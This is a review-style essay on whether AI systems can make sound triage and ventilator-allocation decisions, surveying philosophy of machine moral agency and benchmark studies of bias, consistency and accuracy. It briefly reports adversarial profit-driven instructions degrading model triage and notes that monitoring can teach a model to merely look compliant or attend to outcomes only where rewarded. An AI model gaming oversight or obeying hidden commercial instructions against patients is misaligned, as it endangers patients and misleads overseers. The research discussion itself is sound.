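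A machine could fail this moral Turing test by giving better answers than people do, because the judges would then recognise it as the machine. Allen and his colleagues therefore added a comparative version, in which judges say which set of answers is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person. The choice of person matters because a machine that outdoes a careless person may still be unfit to run a ward.

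Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a moral agent needs no mind, a view they defended as "mind-less morality". Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, summarise their three conditions. The agent must interact with its environment, be able to change itself without immediate outside influence, and adjust how it does so in response to what happens. A program that reassigned ventilators and revised its priorities after each night's deaths might meet all three even if its revisions made matters worse, so agency in this sense doesn't guarantee sound decisions.

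Brophy (2025) makes a more practical case in *Black Box Deployed*. He assumes that language models have no consciousness, genuine understanding or moral agency. He argues that before deploying one, people need to know only whether it reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do, which includes responding to the relevant facts, accepting correction and explaining itself satisfactorily. His ten proposed criteria include agreement with widely accepted norms, sensitivity to context, resilience under attack and moral imagination. He illustrates them with a driverless public bus that faces moral choices on its route.

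Behavioural tests also appear in a separate debate about moral status, which concerns whether people could wrong a machine rather than whether it decides well. In *What Matters for Moral Status*, Danaher argues that if a machine behaves roughly like a being with accepted moral status, people have sufficient grounds for believing that it has moral status too. In *The Turing triage test*, Robert Sparrow imagines a hospital that can save only one of two patients, then replaces one of them with an AI. If the choice is still the same kind of dilemma, the AI has a moral standing comparable to a person's. Despite the name of Sparrow's test, neither test measures skill at triage. Newborn babies have moral status without any such skill, and a system could allocate ventilators impeccably without anyone having a duty to keep it running.

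### What raters thought of AI's moral advice

People who think machines can already meet premise 3 often cite experiments in which the public rated moral advice. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran what they believe were the first systematic versions of both of Allen's tests. They analysed answers from 286 American adults recruited to resemble the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an action, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage and a student on an introductory philosophy course had written the other. The researchers had picked the student's passage as the best of 68 students' attempts.

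Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, though not significantly more compassionate. The effect size was large by the usual conventions (*r* = −0.64, where the minus sign means a preference for GPT-4). This figure reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, but their preference was slight. On a scale from −10 (preferring GPT-4 in all ten pairs) to +10 (preferring the student in all ten), the median score across all the qualities was −1.4. Someone who preferred GPT-4 in five pairs, the student in four and neither in the last would score −1.

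The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. This time 80% of participants were right more than half the time, with an effect size of −0.74, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers because they were better. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length, and GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer on average. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style.

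Undergraduates are a modest standard, so *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) also compared AI with a professional ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes the paper's two studies. In one, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary people. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the New York Times column The Ethicist. GPT-4o scored higher than the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, on almost every measure, but there was no significant difference on nuance.

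Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) say in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. They avoided the problem by using 20 columns that appeared after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one example of Appiah's style to copy. Their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and members of the public. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a tiny difference (*d* = 0.08) that could easily be chance. When raters had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split.

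GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, and newer models would probably do at least as well. These experiments are good evidence that a model can write moral advice people find as useful as an expert's.

### Why good advice is not reliable allocation

Writing good advice is a different task from allocating ventilators. Nobody disputes that armed robbery is wrong, so the passages in the first experiment differed mainly in how well they explained why. The Ethicist's dilemmas are harder, but readers who write in can ignore the advice or ask a friend. No writer had to estimate a patient's chance of survival or give one patient a ventilator that another would die without.

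People's ratings can also be influenced by things that don't make a decision any sounder. In a larger experiment, Meincke and colleagues showed 642 people both pieces of advice, with labels for some and without for others. Participants chose GPT-4's advice 47% of the time with labels and 54% without. The researchers also acknowledge that they couldn't separate the substance of the advice from how smoothly it read. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes how emotional language and displays of confidence make a model seem more human, particularly when it gives moral advice. The same language could make an allocation system's bad decision sound considered.

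Reliability also depends on how consistently a system handles the same kind of question when asked repeatedly. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* reports 100 runs of a psychological test on two versions of ChatGPT in 2023. The test scores how consistently someone rates arguments by their moral quality, even when the arguments support the side they reject. The GPT-4 version averaged 29, with a standard deviation of 11, so one run might easily have given 18 and another 40. A researcher who ran the test only once would not have known whether the score was high or low for that version.

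Agreement with people on average can also hide large errors. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two older models' predictions with the average moral ratings 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. A high correlation means that a model ranks situations in roughly the right order. This is fairly easy when the situations range from plainly good to plainly bad, but harder when patients are competing for a ventilator, because their claims are often similar in strength.

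Finally, the experiments used few cases. Suppose a system handles *n* cases without a serious mistake, and those cases are a random sample of the ones it will meet. At the usual 95% level of confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3 / *n* unless *n* is small. After ten perfect answers it could be 26%, and after fifty it could be 6%, or 60 patients in every 1,000. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases would take about 3,000 cases without a mistake. The raters weren't looking for serious mistakes in the first place. They were saying which advice they liked.

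None of this disproves premise 3. Researchers can give models thousands of allocation cases and count the failures, which would be far better evidence than popularity.

### Two officers who make the same choices

Suppose two triage officers, Elena and Felix, work under the same protocol. Each has to choose whether Ana or Ben gets the ventilator. Both choose Ben and tell Ana's family that Ben had more to gain from it. Elena is acutely aware that both patients may die. Felix doesn't care whether they do, and applies the criteria correctly because he wants to keep his job. Suppose also that the two officers would make the same choice in every other case.

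According to premise 2, their decisions are equally sound. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) give grounds for doubting this in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, which is about weapons that choose their own targets. They argue that even if such a weapon's moral decisions were as good as a soldier's, something would be wrong with using it, because a machine cannot act for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopath who joins the army and kills only legitimate targets, but is unmoved by the moral reasons for sparing anyone else. Most people would be uneasy about him. An army can't always keep such people out, but recruiting them deliberately would be worse, and Purves and colleagues think that deploying autonomous weapons is similar. On this view, a hospital that bought a triage machine would be like one that chose to hire Felix.

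Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations could outweigh the objection, such as the machines making significantly fewer moral mistakes than soldiers do. Applied to triage, their argument would therefore count against a machine that is only as good as Elena, but perhaps not against one that saves many more patients.

Even in this limited form, the objection does not easily explain what Ana's family could complain about. They could say that Felix is callous and that Elena deserves more credit. But if Elena had been on duty, Ana would still not have had the ventilator, and the family would have heard the same explanation. Much of the unease about Felix may come from doubt that a real person like him would go on choosing well. He might not bother to recheck a strange reading at four in the morning. The example stipulates that Felix would not lapse in this way, but that is hard to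 keep in mind when imagining him. If so, the unease is about reliability, which belongs under premise 3.

Many people would accept a fair lottery between patients with equal claims, which also suggests that the decision-maker needn't have reasons of its own. Defenders of the objection can reply that the people who set up the lottery had a reason for it, which was to give each patient the same chance. The same reply applies to a machine that calculates a score from a published protocol, because the committee that wrote the protocol had reasons too. The objection is stronger against a language model that does its own weighing, because if nobody decided how much Ana's extra years should count, there may be no person whose reasons the choice reflects.

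Other philosophers have challenged the comparison with good human decision-makers. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that soldiers don't always act for good reasons either, and argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. In triage, the equivalent would be a third officer who passes over Ana because he dislikes her religion. A machine can't dislike anyone, but it can still reproduce the effects of such dislike if it learns from these officers' records to give the same patients lower priority.

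In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) considers the original argument unsound. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. Purves and Jenkins themselves later wrote, with Michael Skerker, that critics had struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a person does the killing, and the three looked for a better explanation in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*.

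Premise 2 needs one amendment, concerning the reasons a machine gives. A language model often composes its explanation after it has decided, and Brophy accepts that the explanation may not describe what produced the decision. He thinks it can still justify the decision if people can understand it and it appeals to accepted norms, and he calls this "sound confabulation". But telling Ana's family that Ben had more to gain implies that she would have got the ventilator if the figures had been reversed. If the machine chose Ben because his name came first on the list, that implication is false, however good the stated reason is. The reasons given for a sound decision must therefore also fit how the system treats similar cases, as Felix's reasons do.

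### Whether a decision-maker must be able to feel

A more sweeping objection is that machines have no feelings and so cannot be moral agents at all. Behdadi and Munthe find two main arguments for it. One is that competent moral decisions depend on compassion, moral emotions and a conscious grasp of values. The other is that blame and praise make no sense if the recipient can't feel remorse or pride. Only the first argument concerns whether a decision is sound. Jenkins and Purves (2016) note in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that concerns about machines' moral decisions, including those about who gets benefits and who bears burdens, often centre on the lack of empathy.

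Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent needn't feel anything. The consciousness in her title is phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be in pain or to see a colour. She distinguishes it from having information available for memory and reasoning, which she agrees a moral agent needs. She argues that a being without phenomenal consciousness could still act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, the four abilities that moral agency seems to require.

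Semler argues that acting doesn't require consciousness, because ordinary human actions can arise from mental states that have no feel. On the standard philosophical account, people act intentionally when beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do in the right way. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and someone can rely on that belief when packing a passport without being aware of the belief. Some desires come with a feeling, but a teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any inner sensation of wanting. Someone who intends to raise an arm may feel the arm's weight, but that isn't a feeling of intending.

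An opponent could reply that people have such unfelt beliefs and desires only because they are conscious in general. A teacher who had never felt anything might not count as wanting the marker. Moral concepts raise a similar difficulty. Equality seems easy to grasp without feeling anything, but pain is harder. A triage officer who has never struggled to breathe can learn from patients how frightening it is, but she can draw on her own fears, and a machine may have nothing comparable.

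Semler's conclusion is about what is possible, and she doesn't claim that today's models are moral agents. The sufficiency argument doesn't depend on their being moral agents. If feeling is necessary for moral agency, a triage machine without feelings is not a moral agent, but its decisions could still be sound. Brophy takes this position. To show otherwise, a critic would have to identify decisions that a machine gets wrong because it lacks feelings, such as failing to recognise that a patient is too terrified to describe her symptoms. Researchers could test for such mistakes.

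Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far machines should take part in activities whose participants are normally assumed to be moral agents, rather than whether machines are moral agents. For a hospital, this would mean deciding which triage tasks to give a machine and with what checks. Behdadi and Munthe think the two sides in the debate over machine moral agency often use the key terms differently, and that the dispute has little bearing on practice. People can't observe each other's minds directly, so even those who believe that moral agency requires inner states have to rely on outward signs. One philosopher in that camp concludes that people should treat a machine that shows all those signs as if it had the inner states.

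### Unfamiliar cases

The most serious objection to the sufficiency argument concerns premise 3. Every crisis brings cases that nobody has seen before, and a system that has matched people's answers in past cases may not match them in new ones.

MedEthEx, an early program that gave advice on medical ethics, is a simple example of a system that works by matching. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how a medical ethicist trained it. For each possible response to a scenario, such as a patient refusing treatment, she rated how strongly the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just were at stake. She also marked the response she thought right. The program then found a rule that explained all her judgements and applied it to new cases. That rule may not be the one she was following, a problem Graff warned about in learning from examples.

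Suppose a hospital wants to give each ventilator to whichever of two patients will gain more from it. The hospital has records of 1,000 past pairs in which doctors later agreed who that was, and in 950 of them it was the younger patient. A system that had learned only to choose the younger patient, without estimating who would benefit, would score 95% on this test. Then a new infection arrives that kills young adults even on ventilators. Older people usually recover with one, because they have some immunity from a similar disease decades ago. If the younger patient now gains more in only 300 of every 1,000 pairs, the same system's accuracy falls to 30%.

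Aharoni and colleagues raise a similar concern about GPT-4, which could distinguish moral wrongs such as robbery from breaches of convention such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. They point out that criminal psychopaths can do this too. They expect a language model and a person to behave differently in other circumstances, even if they agree in a controlled test, because the model works so differently from a human mind.

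Human officers have some of the same weaknesses. They work by protocol and habit, and one who has favoured the young for twenty years might go on doing so in the new epidemic. Nobody requires her to prove before her shift that she understands the value of life. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who wants to build more ethical weapons, asks only that they behave better than the average soldier. According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, he bases his view of soldiers mainly on a US Army survey from the Iraq War, which found large numbers of admitted and unreported war crimes. Applying his standard to triage would require a similar baseline, such as how often tired officers misjudge patients or depart from their protocol.

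Officers in different hospitals have different habits, so their mistakes partly cancel out, and a colleague with other instincts may object. If a hundred hospitals use the same model, a mistake in it will lead them all to favour the wrong patients at once. A model that matches the average officer could therefore be more dangerous than the officers in an unfamiliar crisis.

Better tests can reduce the danger. In the example, testers who looked only at the 50 past pairs in which the older patient stood to gain more would have seen the system choose wrongly in all of them. Testers could also alter one fact at a time, test the system on an entire type of disaster left out of its training data, or pay people to search for cases in which it fails. They could give the system's test cases to human officers as well. Danaher similarly recommends that testers of moral status keep updating their list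 of behaviours and use varied criteria, because he concedes that an engineer could build a machine to pass any fixed list. He adds that tests of inner workings can be manipulated too.

But testers can only vary the features they think of. Someone has to suspect that a model is using age as a proxy for benefit before looking at those 50 pairs, and the model may have picked up a pattern that no person would think of. Brophy acknowledges that current methods can't provide rigorous guarantees, and that several of his criteria, including moral imagination, are hard to measure precisely in open-ended settings. He also warns that monitoring a model with fixed rules can teach it to look compliant. Testing therefore only partly answers the reliability objection. Varied and adversarial tests can show that a machine is reliable across a wide range of cases, and perhaps more reliable than people, but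 they are weaker evidence about a crisis unlike any they covered.

### Understanding as evidence

A machine may not need inner understanding to make a sound decision, but such understanding may still be the best evidence that it will keep making sound decisions. Danaher accepts that inner states may give a being moral status, and treats behaviour as the evidence for them. In allocation the roles could be reversed, because patients need good decisions and how a machine reaches them is evidence of what it will decide next. Haas and colleagues gave a similar reason for testing moral competence as well as performance.

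Suppose two systems have each made 3,000 sound decisions in a varied test. Researchers examine their internal workings and find that one system's choices depend on its estimates of who will benefit, but they can't work out what the other's choices depend on. Both systems would make a sound decision about Ana and Ben today, and neither family would have grounds to prefer one system to the other. But the hospital should prefer the first system for an epidemic of a new disease, because it is less likely to rely on something that only happened to correlate with benefit in the test.

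Understanding in this sense doesn't include caring. Felix's choices also depend on who will benefit. He could be less dependable than Elena for another reason, because he follows the criteria only while his job depends on it. If the hospital began to reward speed instead of accuracy, he would probably start to cut corners, while Elena might resist. A machine could have a similar weakness if it had learned in training to attend to survival only where that earned a reward. Testers would then need to vary the incentives as well as the patients.

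The more experience a hospital has with a system, the less it needs evidence that the system responds to the right considerations. An emergency department that sees a hundred patients a day can soon compare thousands of predictions with what happened, and may reasonably rely on the results. Severe ventilator shortages are so rare that a system's record will come almost entirely from simulations. Evidence that it responds to the right considerations could then be more useful than testing it on another thousand simulated patients with a familiar disease.

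## Accuracy and irrelevant details in triage tests

Researchers can score two parts of a sound priority decision without settling any ethical dispute: whether a system follows an agreed protocol correctly, and whether its decision stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. Human scores on the same tasks are scarce, so it is often unclear whether a model makes more or fewer errors than a nurse.

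### How START sorts a casualty

START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, is a protocol for disasters with many casualties. A rescuer spends less than a minute on each person, asks up to five questions in a fixed order, and stops at the first answer that settles the category:

1. Can the person walk? If so, the category is green, for minor injuries.
2. Is the person breathing? If not, the rescuer opens the airway. Someone who then starts to breathe is red, for immediate treatment. Someone who doesn't is black, for dead or beyond saving.
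3. Is the person taking more than 30 breaths a minute? If so, red.
4. Is there no pulse at the wrist, or does a fingernail take more than two seconds to regain its colour after the rescuer presses it? If so, red.
5. Can the person follow a simple command? If not, red. If so, yellow, for treatment that can wait a few hours.

One practice case in *TRIAGE*, a benchmark by Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2024), is a 19-year-old woman who looks limp and has a slow pulse. She doesn't answer questions but squeezes the rescuer's fingers when asked. Her breathing is laboured and faster than 30 breaths a minute. She is too limp to walk, so she isn't green. She is breathing, so the rescuer goes on to the third question, which is about her breathing rate. Her rate makes her red, and the rescuer moves on to the next casualty. If she had been taking 24 breaths a minute and had passed the fourth question,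 squeezing the rescuer's fingers would have made her yellow.

A rescuer using START has almost no weighing to do, because its designers did it in advance. A team in a quiet hospital would try to revive someone who isn't breathing, but a rescuer using START opens the airway and moves on if the person still doesn't breathe, because the same minutes could save others. The category also depends only on the casualty's own condition. The 19-year-old is red whether there are three casualties or three hundred, and START does not settle which of two red patients should get the only ambulance. A model could therefore sort every casualty correctly and still have no defensible way to choose between Ana and Ben.

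### The TRIAGE benchmark

Kirch and colleagues took 87 patient descriptions and their official answers from training materials for START and JumpSTART, the version of START for children. They told six models that a bomb had exploded at a football stadium and asked them to sort the casualties. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral's open models Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x22B.

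Each model sorted every patient 15 times, once for each combination of three descriptions of the categories and five sets of instructions. One set added no instructions, another asked the model to follow moral duties, and a third asked it to maximise happiness. The other two were adversarial and told the model that it worked for a company. In one, the company wanted to cut the cost of care, and in the other it wanted to profit from unnecessary treatment.

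All the models except Mistral 7B consistently beat random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. The table shows two models' chances of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, calculated from the researchers' statistical estimates.

| Added instructions | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 75% |
| Follow moral duties | 64% | 71% |
| Maximise happiness | 59% | 58% |
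| Cut costs | 83% | 62% |
| Maximise profit | 33% | 70% |

Some of these differences could be due to chance, including GPT-4's higher score under the cost-cutting instructions. But both ethical instructions significantly lowered GPT-4's score, and the profit instructions more than halved it.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that emphasising ethics can impair decisions in an emergency, and they recommend factual prompts. The ethical instructions may instead have made the models less willing to follow START. A model told to respect each person's dignity may hesitate to give up on a patient who has stopped breathing. The benchmark would score this the same as a mistake, although some people would defend the choice. GPT-4's fall in accuracy under the profit instructions is harder to excuse. It matters in practice because the company that supplies a triage tool can write instructions that patients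 never see.

When the commercial models erred, they mostly gave patients too high a claim on resources, while the two Mistral models mostly gave them too low a claim. Kirch and colleagues consider neglecting a patient the graver error. But in a shortage, giving one patient too much care can mean neglecting another. If a rescuer marks ten yellow patients red, a patient who really is red may have to wait behind them.

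Under the cost-cutting instructions, GPT-3.5 made a neglectful mistake with a 13-year-old girl who had an object lodged in her buttock. Her circulation was good and her mind was clear, but she couldn't walk. GPT-3.5 classified her injury as minor (green). The correct answer was yellow, even though the injury sounds minor, because START reserves green for people who can walk.

No medics took the test, so there is no human score for comparison. The six models also date from 2023 and 2024. Newer tests have mostly used ordinary emergencies instead of disasters. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models assessed 50 written cases, and 89% of their answers gave the right level of urgency. Half of the patients needed to go to an emergency department at once, so a program that sent everyone there would have scored 50%. The models recognised most of the urgent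 cases but more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Yamin and colleagues' study of emergency referrals tested more recent models, each at three levels of reasoning: GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. The cases came from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, that test's designers wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

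The main analysis included 576 versions of these cases, 64 of them emergencies. ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of the emergencies and unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other patients to an emergency department. Other models in the comparison, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies when given no instructions about priorities. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 12% to 28%.

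The ranking of these results depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. ChatGPT Health missed about 33 emergencies and raised about 51 false alarms, a total of 84 errors. A model at the cautious extreme, with no missed emergencies and a false-alarm rate of 28%, would raise 143 false alarms. ChatGPT Health does better if both errors count equally, but worse if a missed emergency counts for more than about 2.8 false alarms. Most doctors would surely put the figure higher.

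Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms, so its default recommendations had made poor use of its own probability estimates. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions closely even with minimal reasoning. The Claude models adjusted their recommendations in the right direction but by too little, especially when the ratio was extreme. GPT-5-mini barely responded when it had little or no time to reason.

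These results have two weaknesses as evidence of accuracy. Each case had 16 versions, so the 64 emergencies seem to come from only four written cases. The main analysis also left out 384 versions in which physicians agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but weren't sure it had to be in an emergency department. When the researchers added these and some textbook cases, and counted the uncertain cases as emergencies, the models' AUCs fell from 0.95–0.99 to 0.88–0.94. Those scores are still good, but doctors would most want help with these borderline cases.

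Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Among patients to whom a model gave a 30% chance of needing emergency care, for example, the share who actually needed it could be quite different. A hospital that applied the threshold formula directly to such probabilities would send too many or too few patients to emergency care. Yamin and colleagues suggest that doctors review a sample of local cases and choose the threshold that works best on them. This compensates for a model whose estimates are consistently too high or too low, as long as the relationship between those estimates and patients' real needs stays the same. A new disease could change that relationship when the hospital is busiest.

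OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, had a different balance of errors on a similar test and leaned towards caution (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*).

### How often doctors get it wrong

At least one study has compared a language model with a physician at choosing the more urgent of two emergency patients. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes the study, which was done at the University of California, San Francisco, and drew on the records of 251,000 visits. The researchers gave the model notes on pairs of patients and compared its choices with the urgency scores the patients had received on arrival. The model picked the patient with the more urgent score in 89% of pairs, according to Healthcare Dive, and a physician who reviewed some of the pairs did about equally well. The scores were human judgements,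 so the physician's result also indicates how often qualified people disagree about who is more urgent.

In one study, a model did better than doctors on the related task of diagnosis. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 76 real emergency patients. Using the information available at triage, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or one close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for the physicians, according to Black Enterprise's *Emergency Room Study Reveals AI Outperformed Doctors*. With 76 patients, the gap between 67% and 55% is about nine people. The records were text only, so the test left out what a doctor can learn by looking at a patient. A wrong diagnosis also doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong priority, since a doctor can see that someone is dangerously ill without knowing why.

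### One label in a patient's record

Accuracy on ordinary records doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore details that shouldn't affect a patient's priority. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested this with real emergency department records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess (UT Southwestern, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026). They paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They then asked three open-source language models which patient was more likely to get worse and which should come first.

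With only neutral clinical information, all three models picked the patient who later got worse much more often than chance. The researchers then added a single detail and checked whether the choice changed. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient who later got worse as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made the models switch to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. This label had a harmful effect with every model and in both hospitals' records. A history of psychiatric emergencies had a similar effect, in up to 9.5% of comparisons.

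A hospital might reply that frequent visits are real evidence, because someone who comes every three weeks is usually fine. In these comparisons, the label was on the patient who later deteriorated, so any switch away from that patient was necessarily a mistake. To find out whether the models overreact, researchers could also put the same label on the other patient in each pair and compare how many choices it corrects with how many it makes wrong. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status, by contrast, caused no consistent harmful shift.

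Stigmatising descriptions did more harm than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The difference is not entirely an effect of wording, because one pair, "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", described different medical situations. But someone who injected heroin that day is, if anything, in more danger than someone in stable treatment, so the second description is a poor reason to make the patient wait.

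Other studies have found more bias related to who the patient is. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) varied 32 details about patients, each with a positive and a negative version, and found discriminatory shifts in triage. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, examined combinations of sex and race. They also found that language models performed better than conventional machine learning when data were missing or came from a different setting. The disagreement about demographic bias may come partly from the models, because results varied considerably between the three in the UT Southwestern study. It may also come partly from the measure, because Jarrett and colleagues looked for shifts that harmed patients who later deteriorated, and a model's answers can shift without harming those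 patients.

Emergency staff similarly tend to take patients less seriously once someone has called them "frequent flyers". But the UT Southwestern experiment tested only models, so it can't show whether nurses would have passed over these patients more or less often than the models did.

### Unpleasant stories and the word "no"

A detail can affect a verdict even when it has nothing to do with the people involved. The short stories that Shaw and colleagues used, already described, were about ordinary experiences such as a picnic or a foul smell. The moral choice began with the word "Later" to make it clearer that it was unrelated to the story. One of the clear-cut choices was whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Shaw and colleagues also used pictures, such as beautiful scenery or a pile of garbage, which had a similar but much weaker effect.

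Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not consistently reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger in two of the small models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. One small model, Qwen3, reasoned that a user who had just dealt with a messy roommate might be in a bad mood, and factored this into its answer. It seems to have predicted what a person in that mood would do, although it had been asked which action to choose.

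Shaw and colleagues suggest collecting the facts in a separate step and giving only the core facts to the model that decides. For triage, this could mean removing a nurse's remarks about the smell of the waiting room before a model compares the patients. But someone has to decide which facts are core, and whoever shortened the notes in Andriy's case might well have cut the mention of the supply convoy.

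Irrelevant details may also sway people. In older psychology experiments, the noise of a lawnmower made people less helpful and the smell of cinnamon rolls made them more helpful. Critics dispute how reliable those experiments were, and none of them involved choosing between patients.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Both the people and the models were biased towards doing nothing rather than acting, but the bias was stronger in the models. A second study with 490 participants confirmed this.

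In a shortage, a bias towards inaction can amount to an allocation principle. Suppose Ben is on a ventilator and isn't improving, and Ana has just arrived and needs one. A model with this bias will tend to leave the ventilator with Ben, because moving it would require an action. This has the same result as first come, first served, even if the hospital has rejected that principle.

Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", whichever course of action the question proposed. A model that answered "no" to both "Should I move the ventilator from Ben to Ana?" and "Should I leave the ventilator with Ben?" would be giving a doctor contradictory advice. Neither GPT-4o nor people showed this tendency, as PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* notes.

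Reasoning models may have less of a bias towards inaction, at least in famous cases. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, which raised the idea of a "utilitarian turn", reported that GPT-4o said "yes" to pulling the lever in the trolley problem 41.5% of the time, while the reasoning model o1-mini did so 99.2% of the time. This is weak evidence about unfamiliar dilemmas, because the trolley problem is so well known that o1-mini may have learned the usual answer.

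### When pairwise choices form a circle

In the San Francisco and UT Southwestern studies, models compared two patients at a time. A hospital or housing agency has to rank everyone, and sensible choices between pairs don't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe would have 55, 12 and 35 years left if they survived, and a ventilator would raise their chances of survival by 40, 55 and 45 percentage points. A doctor favours whoever's chances would rise more, unless one patient has at least 30 more years to live than the other, when she favours the patient with more years. She would then choose Ana over Ben, Ben over Chloe, and Chloe over Ana, so she couldn't rank the three.

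- Ana comes before Ben, because she has 43 more years left.
- Ben comes before Chloe, because the difference in years is only 23 and his chance rises by more.
- Chloe comes before Ana, because the difference in years is only 20 and her chance rises by more.

Each choice has a respectable reason, but together the choices form a circle, so no patient ranks first. If there is one ventilator and the doctor compares two patients, then the winner with the third, the patient who enters last always gets it, and no family would accept that as a reason. Chloe gets the ventilator if the doctor starts with Ana and Ben, but Ana gets it if the doctor starts with Ben and Chloe.

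Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured how often language models' choices form such circles. They used assessments of people seeking homeless services in St. Louis (325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people) and records of 500 emergency patients. Three small models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, compared people two at a time. The researchers ran the models on their own computers because the records were sensitive.

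Three comparisons between three people can come out in eight ways, and two of those are circles, so random choices would produce circles in 25% of groups of three. The researchers' measure of consistency is

1 − (number of circles / largest possible number of circles),

so it is 1 when there are no circles. They also turned each model's choices into a ranking twice, using a different random 40% of the pairs each time, and compared the two rankings. The table converts their results for families and emergency patients into percentages.

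| | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families: groups of three that form a circle | 3.4% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Families: pairs in the opposite order in the second ranking | 6.0% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Emergency patients: groups of three that form a circle | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Emergency patients: pairs in the opposite order in the second ranking | 5.3% | 5.2% | 5.1% |

When comparing families, Llama had the fewest circular preferences (such as A over B, B over C and C over A), but its two rankings differed the most. Qwen had the most circular preferences, but its rankings differed the least. An agency that checked only one of these measures could therefore choose the wrong model for its purpose. For emergency patients, the three models' rankings were about equally stable. Some of the difference between rankings arises because each used different pairs. An agency can reduce that difference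 by running more comparisons, but this would not remove the circular preferences.

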